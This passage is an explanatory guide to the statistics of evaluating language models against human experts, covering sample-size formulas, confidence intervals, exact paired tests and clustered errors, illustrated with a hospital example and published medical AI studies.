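The researcher has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and a low estimate is safer. If R² turned out to be 0.5 in the example with 2,000 answers and 65 expert grades, the study would have the precision of about 126 expert grades instead of 200.

Kim also suggests sending experts a larger share of the answers that the language model grades less accurately. In one example, the language model grades two groups of 500 answers, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match the precision of 200 expert grades, experts need to grade 94 answers, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. If they graded the same share of each group, they would need about 101, so the saving is small.

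Kim's method assumes that the experts' grades are right, so the grading needs as much care as in any other study. The experts shouldn't see the language model's scores, because people tend to approve what they are shown. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* criticises the common practice of having a person review a language model's scores and correct any that seem wrong.

Another way to save expert time is to accept the language model's mark only when the model is confident. *Trust or Escalate* describes a method that does this and guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. But a grader that agrees with people 95% of the time could still inflate the score by five percentage points if all its mistakes were too generous. To detect this, the experts would also need to grade a random sample of the answers the model marked confidently.

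## Deciding how many questions are needed

The hospital's researcher chose 40 questions without working out what they could show. The right number depends on what the hospital will do with the result. Forty may be plenty to find out whether the model gets most questions right. But suppose the hospital will let doctors rely on the model at night if it scores less than ten points below a specialist. The researcher then needs many more questions to distinguish a ten-point shortfall from none.

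It helps to state the smallest important difference in units that decision-makers already use. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed diagnoses and orders for 80 patient encounters, without knowing whether these came from an AI model or from real clinicians. The margin for equivalence was one disagreement per encounter. A doctor can judge whether one more disagreement per encounter would matter, but would find it much harder to judge a fraction of a standard deviation.

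### The precision of a single score

The table shows how far a 95% confidence interval extends on either side of a score, using the usual standard error formula.

| Questions | Score of 50% | Score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31.0 points | ±18.6 points |
| 20 | ±21.9 | ±13.1 |
| 30 | ±17.9 | ±10.7 |
| 50 | ±13.9 | ±8.3 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±5.9 |
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±4.2 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±2.9 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |

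Intervals are widest when the score is 50%, so a researcher who can't predict the score should plan with that column. The figures for 10, 20 and 30 questions at 90% are only a rough guide, because those intervals would extend above 100%. Better methods for small sets give lopsided intervals. *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance* reports that ChatGPT got 78 of 83 neurology exam questions right (94.0%), with an interval from 86.7% to 97.4%, which reaches further below the score than above it.

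The researcher should also decide in advance which groups of questions need their own result. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* used 620 questions, and the interval for OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy extended about six points either side of the estimate. But the questions covered 30 specialties, an average of about 21 per specialty. With a thirtieth of the data, an interval is about 5.5 (√30) times as wide, so the lead in a typical specialty would be uncertain by more than 30 points either way. The paper acknowledges that its data are too limited to give estimates for individual specialties.

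### Miller's sample-size formula

Most studies need to measure a difference between two scores. For two models that answer the same questions, Miller gives the number of questions as

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The terms are:

- **δ** is the smallest true difference in accuracy that the study should be able to detect.
- **z_α/2** sets the risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, it is 1.96.
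- **z_β** sets the power, which is the probability of detecting a true difference of δ. For 80% power, it is 0.84.
- **ω²** measures how much the gap between the models varies from question to question. It is small if both models find the same questions hard.
- **σ_A²** and **σ_B²** measure how much each model's score on a single question varies when it answers that question again.
- **K_A** and **K_B** are the number of times each model answers each question.

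Miller's example asks for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, with ω² = 1/9 and no variation between repeated answers. The two z values add up to 2.80, and the square of that is 7.85, so

n = 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969

The value of 1/9 for ω² is meant to describe two models whose chances of success on each question range evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, but it seems to be an arithmetic slip. Each model's variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so ω² should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which gives 727 questions. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one-third. The numbers were only illustrative, so this hardly affects Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

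Separating models with similar scores can take far more than 1,000 questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with about 12,000 questions. For four of the nine pairs, the full test was too small to give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap the size of the one observed.

If the number of questions is fixed, the formula can be rearranged to give the minimum detectable difference:

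δ = 2.80 × √( (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n )

In another example, Miller keeps ω² at 1/9 and sets σ² to 1/6 for each model. With 50 questions answered once, the bracketed sum is 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 4/9 ≈ 0.444, and δ is 2.80 × √(0.444/50) ≈ 26 points. With ten answers per question, the sum falls to 0.144 and δ falls to about 15 points. The table gives results for other designs.

| Questions | 1 answer each | 2 answers | 4 answers | 10 answers | Unlimited answers |
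|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.4 points | 20.9 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 18.7 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| 200 | 13.2 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The minimum detectable difference is larger than the difference needed for a significant result. With 50 questions answered once, a measured gap of 18.5 points (1.96 standard errors) would be significant. But if the true gap were 18.5 points, the measured gap would fall below that threshold half the time by chance. If the true gap were 26 points, the measured gap would be significant 80% of the time.

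### When repeats help

Collecting repeated answers to each question reduces only the variation between runs of the model. Even with unlimited answers to each of 50 questions, we could detect only a difference of about 13 points or more between two models, because a different set of 50 questions might favour the other model.

For the same number of answers, new questions are always better than repeats. In the table, 200 answers from each model are enough to detect a difference of 13.2 points if they cover 200 questions, but the difference must be 17.5 points if they cover 50 questions four times. Repeats are worthwhile when they take little extra effort, as they often do because they don't need another reference answer.

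How much it helps to repeat each question also depends on how often the model changes its answer. Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) tested Prof. Valmed, a chatbot certified as a medical device in Europe, in *Evaluating the First CE-Marked LLM-Based Chatbot for Evidence-Based Neurology*. They asked it 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines, four times each. The ratings of its answers varied on only 17 questions (13.1%).

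Prof. Valmed answered 130 questions four times each and got 76.2% right. With one answer per question, the 95% interval would be about 7.3 points either side. Averaging the four answers would narrow this only to about 6.6 points, even if each of the 17 questions with varying answers had two right and two wrong. Asking 520 different questions once each would narrow it to 3.7 points.

Kirschner and colleagues used the most common rating for each question instead of an average. If the chatbot gets a question right three times out of four, that question counts as fully right, but a doctor who asks once has a one-in-four chance of a wrong answer. Wang points out that combining answers by majority vote can change the expected score, while averaging their scores does not.

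Repeats are more useful for comparing two similar models. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so much of the variation between questions cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The variation between runs doesn't cancel out, and Wang found that it was typically the larger source of error in such comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models needed to differ by about 11 points for a significant result when each answered every problem once and their scores weren't paired by problem. Pairing the scores reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduced it to between 2 and 4.

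Experts remember questions they have already answered, so these gains are smaller in a comparison with people. Under Miller's assumptions, if the model answers 50 questions ten times each and one specialist answers them once, the smallest difference the study can detect is about 21 points, not 15. Having three specialists answer every question would lower this to 17 points, assuming they are equally good and differ only by chance.

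A small pilot can show whether it is useful to ask each question more than once. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, the models gave consistent answers to 93–95% of single-choice questions but only 72–84% of multiple-choice ones, which presumably had several right options. Repeats would therefore help more with multiple-choice questions.

If a model nearly always gives the same answer, rewording the question may reveal more than repeating it. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* found that models' ratings were very consistent when the prompt stayed the same, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.93. But when the wording changed, the correlation between the study's results averaged only 0.53.

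### Counting repeats as questions

Counting repeated answers as extra questions makes the confidence interval too narrow. *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool* collected 30 answers to each of 30 questions about dental X-rays. It reports an accuracy of 34.1%, with a 95% interval of 31.0% to 37.2%, which is the interval for 900 independent questions. But for 15 of the questions, all 30 answers got the same grade, and ChatGPT answered seven of those questions correctly every time. The published counts imply that an interval based on 30 questions would extend at least 14 percentage points either side of the estimate, rather than about three.

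Answers from different models to the same question aren't independent either. *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine* planned for at least 70 responses and collected 75, by putting 15 questions to five chatbots. The paper now acknowledges that it has only 15 independently sampled questions, so the original calculation doesn't show that the study had enough power. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* handled the same design better. It had 220 responses but treated its 44 questions as the sample, and it warned that the study was poorly suited to finding small differences in how often answers were unsafe. (Several questions about one patient raise a similar problem, and Miller gives a version of the formula for them.)

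### Questions needed for non-inferiority

The hospital wants to rule out a large shortfall, so its calculation starts from the non-inferiority margin. It also needs an estimate of how often the model and the specialist will differ, meaning that one is right and the other wrong. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that questions which both get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. If the two are equally accurate and each answers once, the bracket in Miller's formula equals the share of questions on which they differ. Writing q for this share and m for the margin gives

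n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / m² = 7.85 × q / m²

The 1.96 now corresponds to a one-sided risk of 2.5%, because the study only has to show that the model isn't worse by more than m. This is the same as requiring the lower end of a 95% interval to lie above −m. If the model and the specialist differ on 20% of questions, a ten-point margin needs 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.10² ≈ 157 questions. A five-point margin needs four times as many, or 628.

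| Share of questions on which they differ | 15-point margin | 10-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 79 | 314 |
| 20% | 70 | 157 | 628 |
| 30% | 105 | 236 | 942 |

These numbers assume that the model is exactly as accurate as the specialist. With a ten-point margin, a model that is actually two points worse is only eight points above the limit, so the comparison needs 245 questions instead of 157. If the model is two points better, 109 are enough.

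In the earlier example, the model and one specialist differed on 12 of the hospital's 40 questions, or 30%. The hospital would therefore need about 236 questions for a ten-point margin. With only 40 questions, a model as accurate as the specialist would pass about one time in five.

A researcher who uses an existing test should do this calculation too. Kirschner and colleagues didn't calculate power because they used the whole of an established set of questions. A fixed set still has a minimum detectable difference. If two tools differed on 20% of the 127 questions in the paired analysis (Prof. Valmed refused the other three), the study would have 80% power to detect only gaps of at least 11 percentage points, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Six tools scored higher than Prof. Valmed, but not significantly, and the study can't show that they were no better.

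### The trap of a "medium" effect

Power calculators require an effect size, and many researchers enter a conventional value such as "medium" without considering what it means for their study.

Suppose experts compare two AI tools' answers to 92 queries and choose the better answer each time. Detecting a conventional medium effect, w = 0.3, with 80% power takes 7.85 / 0.3² ≈ 88 queries, so 92 are enough if the true effect is at least that large. In this test, w = 0.3 means that experts prefer one tool 65% of the time and the other 35%. If the true split were 55 to 45, the study would detect it only about 16% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 785 queries.

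The problem is worse in a paired comparison of right and wrong answers, where a medium effect is a mean difference of half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). Suppose that on 20% of questions, either the model or the expert is right and the other is wrong. The gap between their scores can be at most 20 percentage points, and it is that large only if the same one is right on all of those questions. The standard deviation of the differences is then √(0.20 − 0.20²) = 0.4, so d = 0.20/0.4 = 0.5. A study with just enough questions to detect a medium effect could therefore reliably detect only the largest possible gap here.

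Assuming a conventional effect size often gives a small sample. *Comparative performance of four large language models in generating evidence-based exercise prescriptions* assumed a medium effect, calculated a minimum of 24 patient profiles, and tested 30. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which describes a system for extracting patient histories from psychiatric records, chose a "large" effect of w = 0.5 with 95% power and needed 52 documents. In the example with two tools, w = 0.5 would be a split of 75 to 25. With w = 0.1, the same formula gives 1,299 documents.

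*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* shows how a study's purpose should change the sample size calculation. Detecting a medium effect required a sample of only 34 in each of its five studies. But the paper's main claim was that tests written by ChatGPT were similar to the originals, so it pooled the studies into a sample of 467 and used a much narrower margin of 0.2 standard deviations.

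It is better to choose a difference that matters in practice and check that the sample size calculation uses it. *From algorithms to operating room* named five points as the smallest clinically important difference between models on an anaesthesiology exam. Its calculation gave 331 questions per model, but the effect size came from the accuracies the researchers expected (60% to 71%), not from the five points. If each model had answered different questions, detecting a five-point gap with 80% power would have taken about 1,420 questions per model. The study used 5,647, which was more than enough.

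A researcher who can't enlarge the sample can still report how small a difference it could detect. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* reports that its 25 paired evaluations could detect a difference of about 0.52 points in satisfaction, assuming a standard deviation of one point. Readers can then decide whether half a point on the rating scale would matter to them.

The number of questions needed also depends on the number of comparisons. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that the smallest effect 100 paired items can detect is d = 0.28 for a single comparison, but d = 0.48 after correcting for all 666 pairs of 37 models. For a model and an expert who differ on 20% of questions, this raises the smallest detectable difference between their scores from about 12 percentage points to 19. The hospital should therefore name one main comparison before it starts.

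### Subsets of large benchmarks

Researchers sometimes have thousands of questions, more than they can use. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tests how well a small subset reproduces the rankings from a full benchmark. Its measure is the minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD), the smallest gap between two models on the full benchmark at which the subset puts them in the same order at least 80% of the time.

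They used existing results from hundreds of models and repeatedly split the models into two groups. One group helped to choose the questions, and the other tested the resulting subset. They also tried choosing questions at random. These are the MDADs for MMLU-Pro:

| How the questions were chosen | 50 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.6 points | 4.4 points |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.2 | 3.7 |
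| Anchor Points | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Anchor Points groups questions on which earlier models performed similarly, then picks one question to represent each group. tinyBenchmarks also groups questions, but uses a statistical model of their difficulty. Both did better than random selection when the subset was small, but the advantage had largely disappeared by about 250 questions. With 25 questions and models of similar size, no method could reliably rank pairs of models less than five points apart, and about half of the pairs were that close.

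Agreeing with a full benchmark is a much weaker goal than finding a significant difference, so an MDAD of 6.6 points doesn't mean that 50 questions are much more powerful than Miller's formula suggests. A subset only has to put the better model ahead, by any amount, and it can be wrong one time in five, whereas guessing would be wrong half the time. The true gap has to be only about 0.84 standard errors for the order to be right 80% of the time, but 2.80 for the result to be significant 80% of the time. By the second standard, the smallest gap the 50 random questions could detect is about 22 points.

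The full benchmark is also only a sample of the questions the researcher cares about, and some of its reference answers may be wrong. A subset that reproduced its rankings perfectly would also reproduce any errors in them. Yauney and colleagues checked whether subsets could predict rankings on questions held back from the selection. Performance was almost unchanged when they selected from the whole benchmark, and somewhat worse when they selected from each subject separately. This is good evidence that the methods work on similar questions, but it doesn't show that they would work on questions from a hospital's doctors.

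Random selection is safer than Anchor Points for comparing models with experts. Anchor Points relies on patterns in how earlier models answered, and people may find different questions hard. A subset that ranks two models in the same order as the full set could still favour a model over a specialist, or the reverse.

### Dividing effort among questions, repeats and graders

Suppose the hospital has 40 hours of specialists' time. Each new question takes 30 minutes, to write and check a reference answer and to collect and grade one specialist's answer. Grading each of the model's answers takes another two minutes. Under Miller's assumptions, the options include:

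| Model's answers per question | Questions the hospital can afford | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 21.6 points |
| 3 | 66 | 19.9 points |
| 10 | 48 | 21.9 points |

Three answers per question give the best result of these, though not by much. The general formula for the best number of model answers is

K = √( σ_A² / (ω² + σ_B²) × cost of a new question / cost of another answer )

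Here that is √(0.6 × 15) = 3. If a matching rule made grading nearly effortless, more repeats would be worthwhile. If the questions came with reliable reference answers and specialists' scores, adding a question would take little more work than a repeat, and one answer per question would be best.

Extra graders reduce grading error but, like repeats, can't make up for an unrepresentative set of questions. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3* assumed a medium effect size and calculated that it needed 43 expert raters. That calculation doesn't show how many questions about weight-loss surgery they should rate. In the neurology study, the two main raters agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.95), so a third opinion on every answer would have added very little precision.

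Two recent comparisons of medical AI tools divided their graders' time differently. In one study, according to an article in JMIR, a medical journal, three of 12 physicians rated each response to 100 real clinical queries. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools* spread 1,156 comparisons over 620 questions, an average of fewer than two per question. Rating each response three times makes the verdict on that response more reliable, but spreading the ratings over more questions usually makes the overall result more precise.

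Suppose a study can collect 300 ratings, and 60% of the variation in ratings comes from the questions and 40% from the graders. Using 300 questions with one rating each would make the interval about a third narrower than using 100 questions with three ratings each. This assumes that adding questions takes no extra work, which is closer to the truth in a preference study, where nobody has to write reference answers. Two people should still grade some of the same answers, because otherwise the researcher can't measure how much graders disagree.

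### When a few questions are enough

**Very large differences show up even in small question sets.** If a specialist gets 95% of questions right and a model gets 30%, about a dozen questions will usually reveal the difference. In *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance*, Claude scored 79.5% on the 83 neurology questions, while ChatGPT and Gemini both scored 94.0%. Claude's score was significantly lower than ChatGPT's even after correction for multiple comparisons. ChatGPT and Gemini differed on four questions, which suggests a true gap of no more than about five points. However, four disagreements are too few for the usual formula to be reliable.

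**One example can prove that something is possible.** Wang notes that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. The chance of guessing such a solution is close to zero, so a single success is strong evidence of ability. But this doesn't justify ranking models on a small set of hard tasks. Once several models can solve some of the tasks, luck affects which ones each model solves, and the usual calculations apply again. Wang suggests getting more information from each task, for example by examining how the model solved it, as an interviewer would.

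A single dangerous answer likewise proves that a model can give one, but finding none in a small set is only weak evidence that it can't. If 1% of a model's answers were dangerous, 40 questions would give only a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one, and it would take 299 questions to raise that chance to 95%.

**A pilot study can be small**, because its purpose is to test the procedure and supply rough numbers for planning. The hospital's 40 questions would make a good pilot. They would show how long the specialists take, whether the grading instructions work and how often the model and the specialists differ.

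Those numbers will be imprecise. The 12 disagreements in 40 questions give a rate of 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 44%. For a ten-point margin, the main study could therefore need from about 125 to 350 questions, so it is sensible to plan for more than the central estimate of 236. The difference to detect should still come from the hospital's decision about how much worse than a specialist the model can be, not from the gap observed in the pilot, which could be many points too large or too small.

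## Analysing results from a few dozen questions

The usual formulas for error bars and significance tests assume a large number of independent questions. With only 40 or 50 questions, they can produce intervals that include impossible scores or indicate a difference that isn't there. *TheoPhysEval* is a good example because its results on 50 problems include a near-perfect score and some very large gaps between agents. Chandra and colleagues tested five agents, each a model combined with software that lets it use tools. With web access, GPT-6-Astra solved 49 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21.

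### Intervals for a single score

For 49 out of 50, the usual standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 50), or 2.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 94% to 102%. Cutting it off at 100% would still leave the lower end too high. The formula calculates the standard error from the observed score, and a score close to 100% makes it too small. An agent that solved all 50 problems would have a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

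The **Wilson interval** avoids this by working backwards from each possible true accuracy. It includes an accuracy if the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that this accuracy would produce. If Astra's true accuracy were 89.5%, the standard error would be 4.3 points, and a score of 98% would be just within reach. The ends of the interval are

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

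where p is the score, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. For Astra, this gives 89.5% to 99.6%.

A **Bayesian interval** starts from a prior, which is a description of how plausible each accuracy was before the test. The simplest prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After 49 right answers and one wrong one, the plausibility of an accuracy θ is proportional to θ⁴⁹(1 − θ), which is a beta distribution with parameters 50 and 2. Cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end leaves a range of 89.6% to 99.5%. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being in this range, which is not what an ordinary 95% confidence interval means.

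| Agent | Solved | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 49 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 84.5% to 99.5% | 81.2% to 96.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 55.1% to 80.9% | 54.2% to 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 40.2% to 67.8% | 40.4% to 67.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 28.3% to 55.7% | 29.4% to 55.8% |

The choice of method matters most for scores near 0 or 100%. The hospital's model answered 30 of 40 questions correctly, which gives an interval of 60% to 86% by the Wilson method and 62% to 88% by the usual formula.

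These intervals already account for random variation in each agent's single run and in the choice of problems, but not for similarities between problems or for how the organisers found their contributors.

### How badly the usual interval does

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often different intervals contain the true accuracy. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula for large samples. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and, for each one, simulated 200 question sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with smaller sets.

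This happens partly because the usual interval has zero width, and so misses the true accuracy, when a model gets every question wrong or every question right. With ten questions, those are two of the 11 possible scores. If every true accuracy is equally likely, so is every score, and the interval can contain the true accuracy at most 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time.

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true accuracy about as often as they should. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed answers, gave intervals that were too narrow. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

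The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because the prior matched the way Bowyer and colleagues had generated the accuracies. When they simulated mostly strong or mostly weak models instead, the Bayesian intervals were less accurate, but generally still at least as good as the usual ones, especially for small question sets.

Miller recommends the usual method, arguing that with many questions it works for any kind of score, including partial credit, and that it extends easily to related questions and paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of questions. For 900 right answers out of 1,000, the usual interval is 88.1% to 91.9% and the Wilson interval is 88.0% to 91.7%. But Bowyer and colleagues argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse for large sets.

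For right-or-wrong answers to a few dozen questions, Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger argument, but the Wilson formula doesn't work for rubric scores. With about 40 rubric scores, the usual method is reasonable if most answers get less than full marks and the researcher replaces 1.96 with 2.02 to allow for estimating the standard deviation from so few scores.

### When there are no errors

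Suppose the hospital checks 30 answers for dangerous advice and finds none. If the true rate of dangerous answers is r, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 9.5%, so the hospital can rule out rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out a rate of one in 11.

Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives a quick approximation, here 10%. The exact bound is 7.2% with 40 answers and 5.8% with 50. These bounds are one-sided because the rate can't be below zero. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided interval would be a little higher, at 11.6% for 30 answers.

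### The exact paired test

Astra solved three more problems than Opus. To test whether that could be luck, the researcher first sorts the problems by who solved them. Every problem that Opus solved, Astra solved too:

| | Opus right | Opus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Astra right** | 46 | 3 |
| **Astra wrong** | 0 | 1 |

The exact paired test, also called the exact McNemar test, uses only the problems that one agent got right and the other got wrong. If the agents were equally accurate, the chance that the same agent would get all three of these problems right is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. This p-value is far above 0.05, so the test doesn't show that Astra is better than Opus.

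Gemini's 34 problems were also all among Astra's 49, so that split is 15 to 0. The p-value is 2 × (1/2)¹⁵, or about 0.00006, so fifty problems were more than enough to establish this difference.

The usual formula for paired scores is unreliable when the answerers differ on so few questions. It gives a p-value of about 0.07 for Astra against Opus. If the split had been 4 to 0, it would have given about 0.04, which counts as significant, but the exact p-value is 0.125. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that switches to the exact test when the answerers differ on fewer than 25 questions.

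At least six questions have to split, all in the same direction, for the p-value to fall below 0.05. A few splits the other way raise the requirement:

| Questions only the weaker answerer got right | Questions only the stronger one must get right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 |

In the hospital's earlier comparison, the model alone was right on five questions and the specialist alone on seven. The p-value is 0.77.

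Because of these minimums, nobody could do significantly better on these 50 problems than Astra, which left only one unsolved, or Opus, which left only four. To compare stronger agents, researchers will need harder problems or many more of them.

The same test can compare one agent under two conditions. Without web access, Astra solved 46 problems, all of them among the 49 it had solved with the web. The split is again 3 to 0, so the drop from 98% to 92% could be due to chance.

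The totals are sometimes enough to compare two agents, even if we don't know which problems each one solved. Opus failed four problems, one of which nobody solved, so Gemini solved at most three that Opus didn't. The problems that only one of them solved must therefore split between 12 to 0 and 15 to 3 in Opus's favour, and the p-value is below 0.01 either way. For Gemini against DeepSeek, the split could be anywhere from 7 to 0, which is significant, to 22 to 15, which isn't, so that comparison needs the results for each problem.

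A Bayesian analysis can also estimate the probability that one agent is better. The simplest method Bowyer and colleagues describe, which ignores the pairing, gives a probability of about 90% that Astra is more accurate than Opus. That may be enough for a physicist choosing which agent to use, but there is still about a 10% chance that Opus is at least as accurate.

### Preferences

When experts choose the better of two answers, the researcher can apply the same test to the numbers of wins and losses, leaving out ties. If neither side is better, each is equally likely to win any comparison that isn't a tie.

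| Comparisons without a tie | Wins needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 40 | 27 |
| 50 | 33 |
| 100 | 61 |

At least 33 wins in 50 comparisons are needed to show that experts prefer a model, so 32 wins (64%) are not quite enough. Even with 33 wins, the Wilson interval for the win rate runs from 52% to 78%.

### Repeated answers are not new questions

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Patient Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, asked three models 25 questions about clogged arteries. They asked each question five times in English and five times in Chinese, which gave 250 answers per model. Three cardiologists rated all the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

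The formula for the effective number of experts also works for repeated answers, where the result is called the effective sample size:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of answers, m is the number of answers to each question, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. The study doesn't give ρ. If it is 0.8, the 250 answers count as 250 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 30, independent answers. If it is 1, they count as 25.

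Li and colleagues handled most of this correctly. They averaged the five ratings for each question and compared the models on 25 averages in each language, which is the simplest solution and needs no estimate of ρ. However, they used tests meant for models that answered different questions. A paired test would usually have been more sensitive, so their significant results probably stand.

They also counted "good responses", questions where a model's average ratings passed certain thresholds. In English, DeepSeek R1 had 24 out of 25, ChatGPT-4o had 21 and Gemini had 12. All three models failed the one question that DeepSeek failed, so its lead over ChatGPT-4o is a 3-to-0 split, with the same p-value of 0.25 as Astra's lead over Opus. Its lead over Gemini is 12 to 0, which is highly significant. DeepSeek did score significantly higher than ChatGPT-4o on accuracy, which the cardiologists rated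 on a six-point scale that carries more information than a pass or fail.

Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026), in *AI in respiratory care*, counted repeats as separate questions, as the study of dental X-rays did. They asked six models the same 60 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about chronic lung disease once a day for a week, then analysed the results as 420 answers per model. Kimi K1.5 got 97.1% right, with a 95% interval of 95.1% to 98.4%. Gemini 3 got 89.5%, with an interval of 86.2% to 92.1%.

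Al-waqeerah and colleagues acknowledge that the answers were not fully independent, but call the findings robust because every comparison between models had a p-value below 0.001. Those p-values come from tests that assume independence, so they can't show that the findings hold without it.

If all 420 answers were independent, each model's daily total would vary as much as if it had answered 60 new questions each day. Across the six models, the variance of the daily totals was only about 45% of that level. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.55 between answers to the same question, so the 420 answers give about as much information as single answers to 420 / (1 + 6 × 0.55), or 98, different questions.

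The intervals should therefore be about twice as wide. Gemini's would run from about 82% to 94%. The gap between Kimi and Gemini shrinks from 4.5 standard errors to 2.2, which is weak evidence of a difference when there are 15 pairs of models to compare.

### Related questions

A single error can also affect a model's answers to several questions. Chandra and colleagues report that GLM solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without. They attribute this surprising result largely to a set of linked problems about the electronic structure of materials. With web access, GLM made a sign error early in its analysis that spread to the other problems in the set, so one mistake counted as several failures. Three other problems concern the same duality between quantum field theories, applied to systems with 12, 13 and 14 nodes. The 50 problems therefore probably provide somewhat less information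 than 50 independent ones would, and the intervals above are slightly too narrow.

A clustered standard error allows for this. Suppose the hospital wrote five questions about each of eight patients, and the model got 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of them right. The total is 30 out of 40, or an average of 3.75 per patient. The researcher then takes four steps:

1. Subtract 3.75 from each patient's total, which gives 1.25 four times, then 0.25, −0.75, −1.75 and −2.75.
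2. Square these differences and add them up, which gives 17.5.
3. Take the square root, 4.18.
4. Divide by the number of questions, 40, which gives 0.105.

The clustered standard error is 10.5 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the ordinary standard error, which assumes the questions are independent. These 40 questions therefore give only about as much precision as 17 independent questions. If the model's totals had been close to 3.75 for every patient, the clustered standard error would have been smaller than the ordinary one.

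The effect can be large in real tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. For RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it was 10% larger than the ordinary one.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on them were too narrow for small question sets, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave the right coverage. For the eight patients, the hospital could at least replace 1.96 with 2.36 to allow for having only eight groups. The interval would then extend 25 percentage points either side of 75%, which is too wide to be much use.

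### Samples of questions and samples of graders

Many studies collect ratings from several graders on the same questions, so both the questions and the graders are samples.

Suppose 100 graders each compare two models' answers to the same ten questions, which gives 1,000 ratings. If 30% of the variation in ratings comes from the questions, 10% from the graders and 60% from everything else, the variance of the average rating is

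0.3/10 + 0.1/100 + 0.6/1,000 = 0.0316

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.18 (in units of the standard deviation of a single rating). Nearly all of it comes from having only ten questions, so recruiting another 100 graders would barely reduce it. With 100 questions and ten graders, the number of ratings would be the same, but the standard error would be 0.12.

A common shortcut is to average each grader's ratings and treat the 100 averages as the data. This gives a standard error of only 0.04 because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In this example, the researcher would find a "significant" difference about two times in three even if the models were equally good.

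In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark drew attention to this mistake in experiments where people respond to a small set of words. Researchers had generalised from those words to the whole language without testing whether other words would give the same result. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to show that tests that treated only the people or only the words as a sample could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

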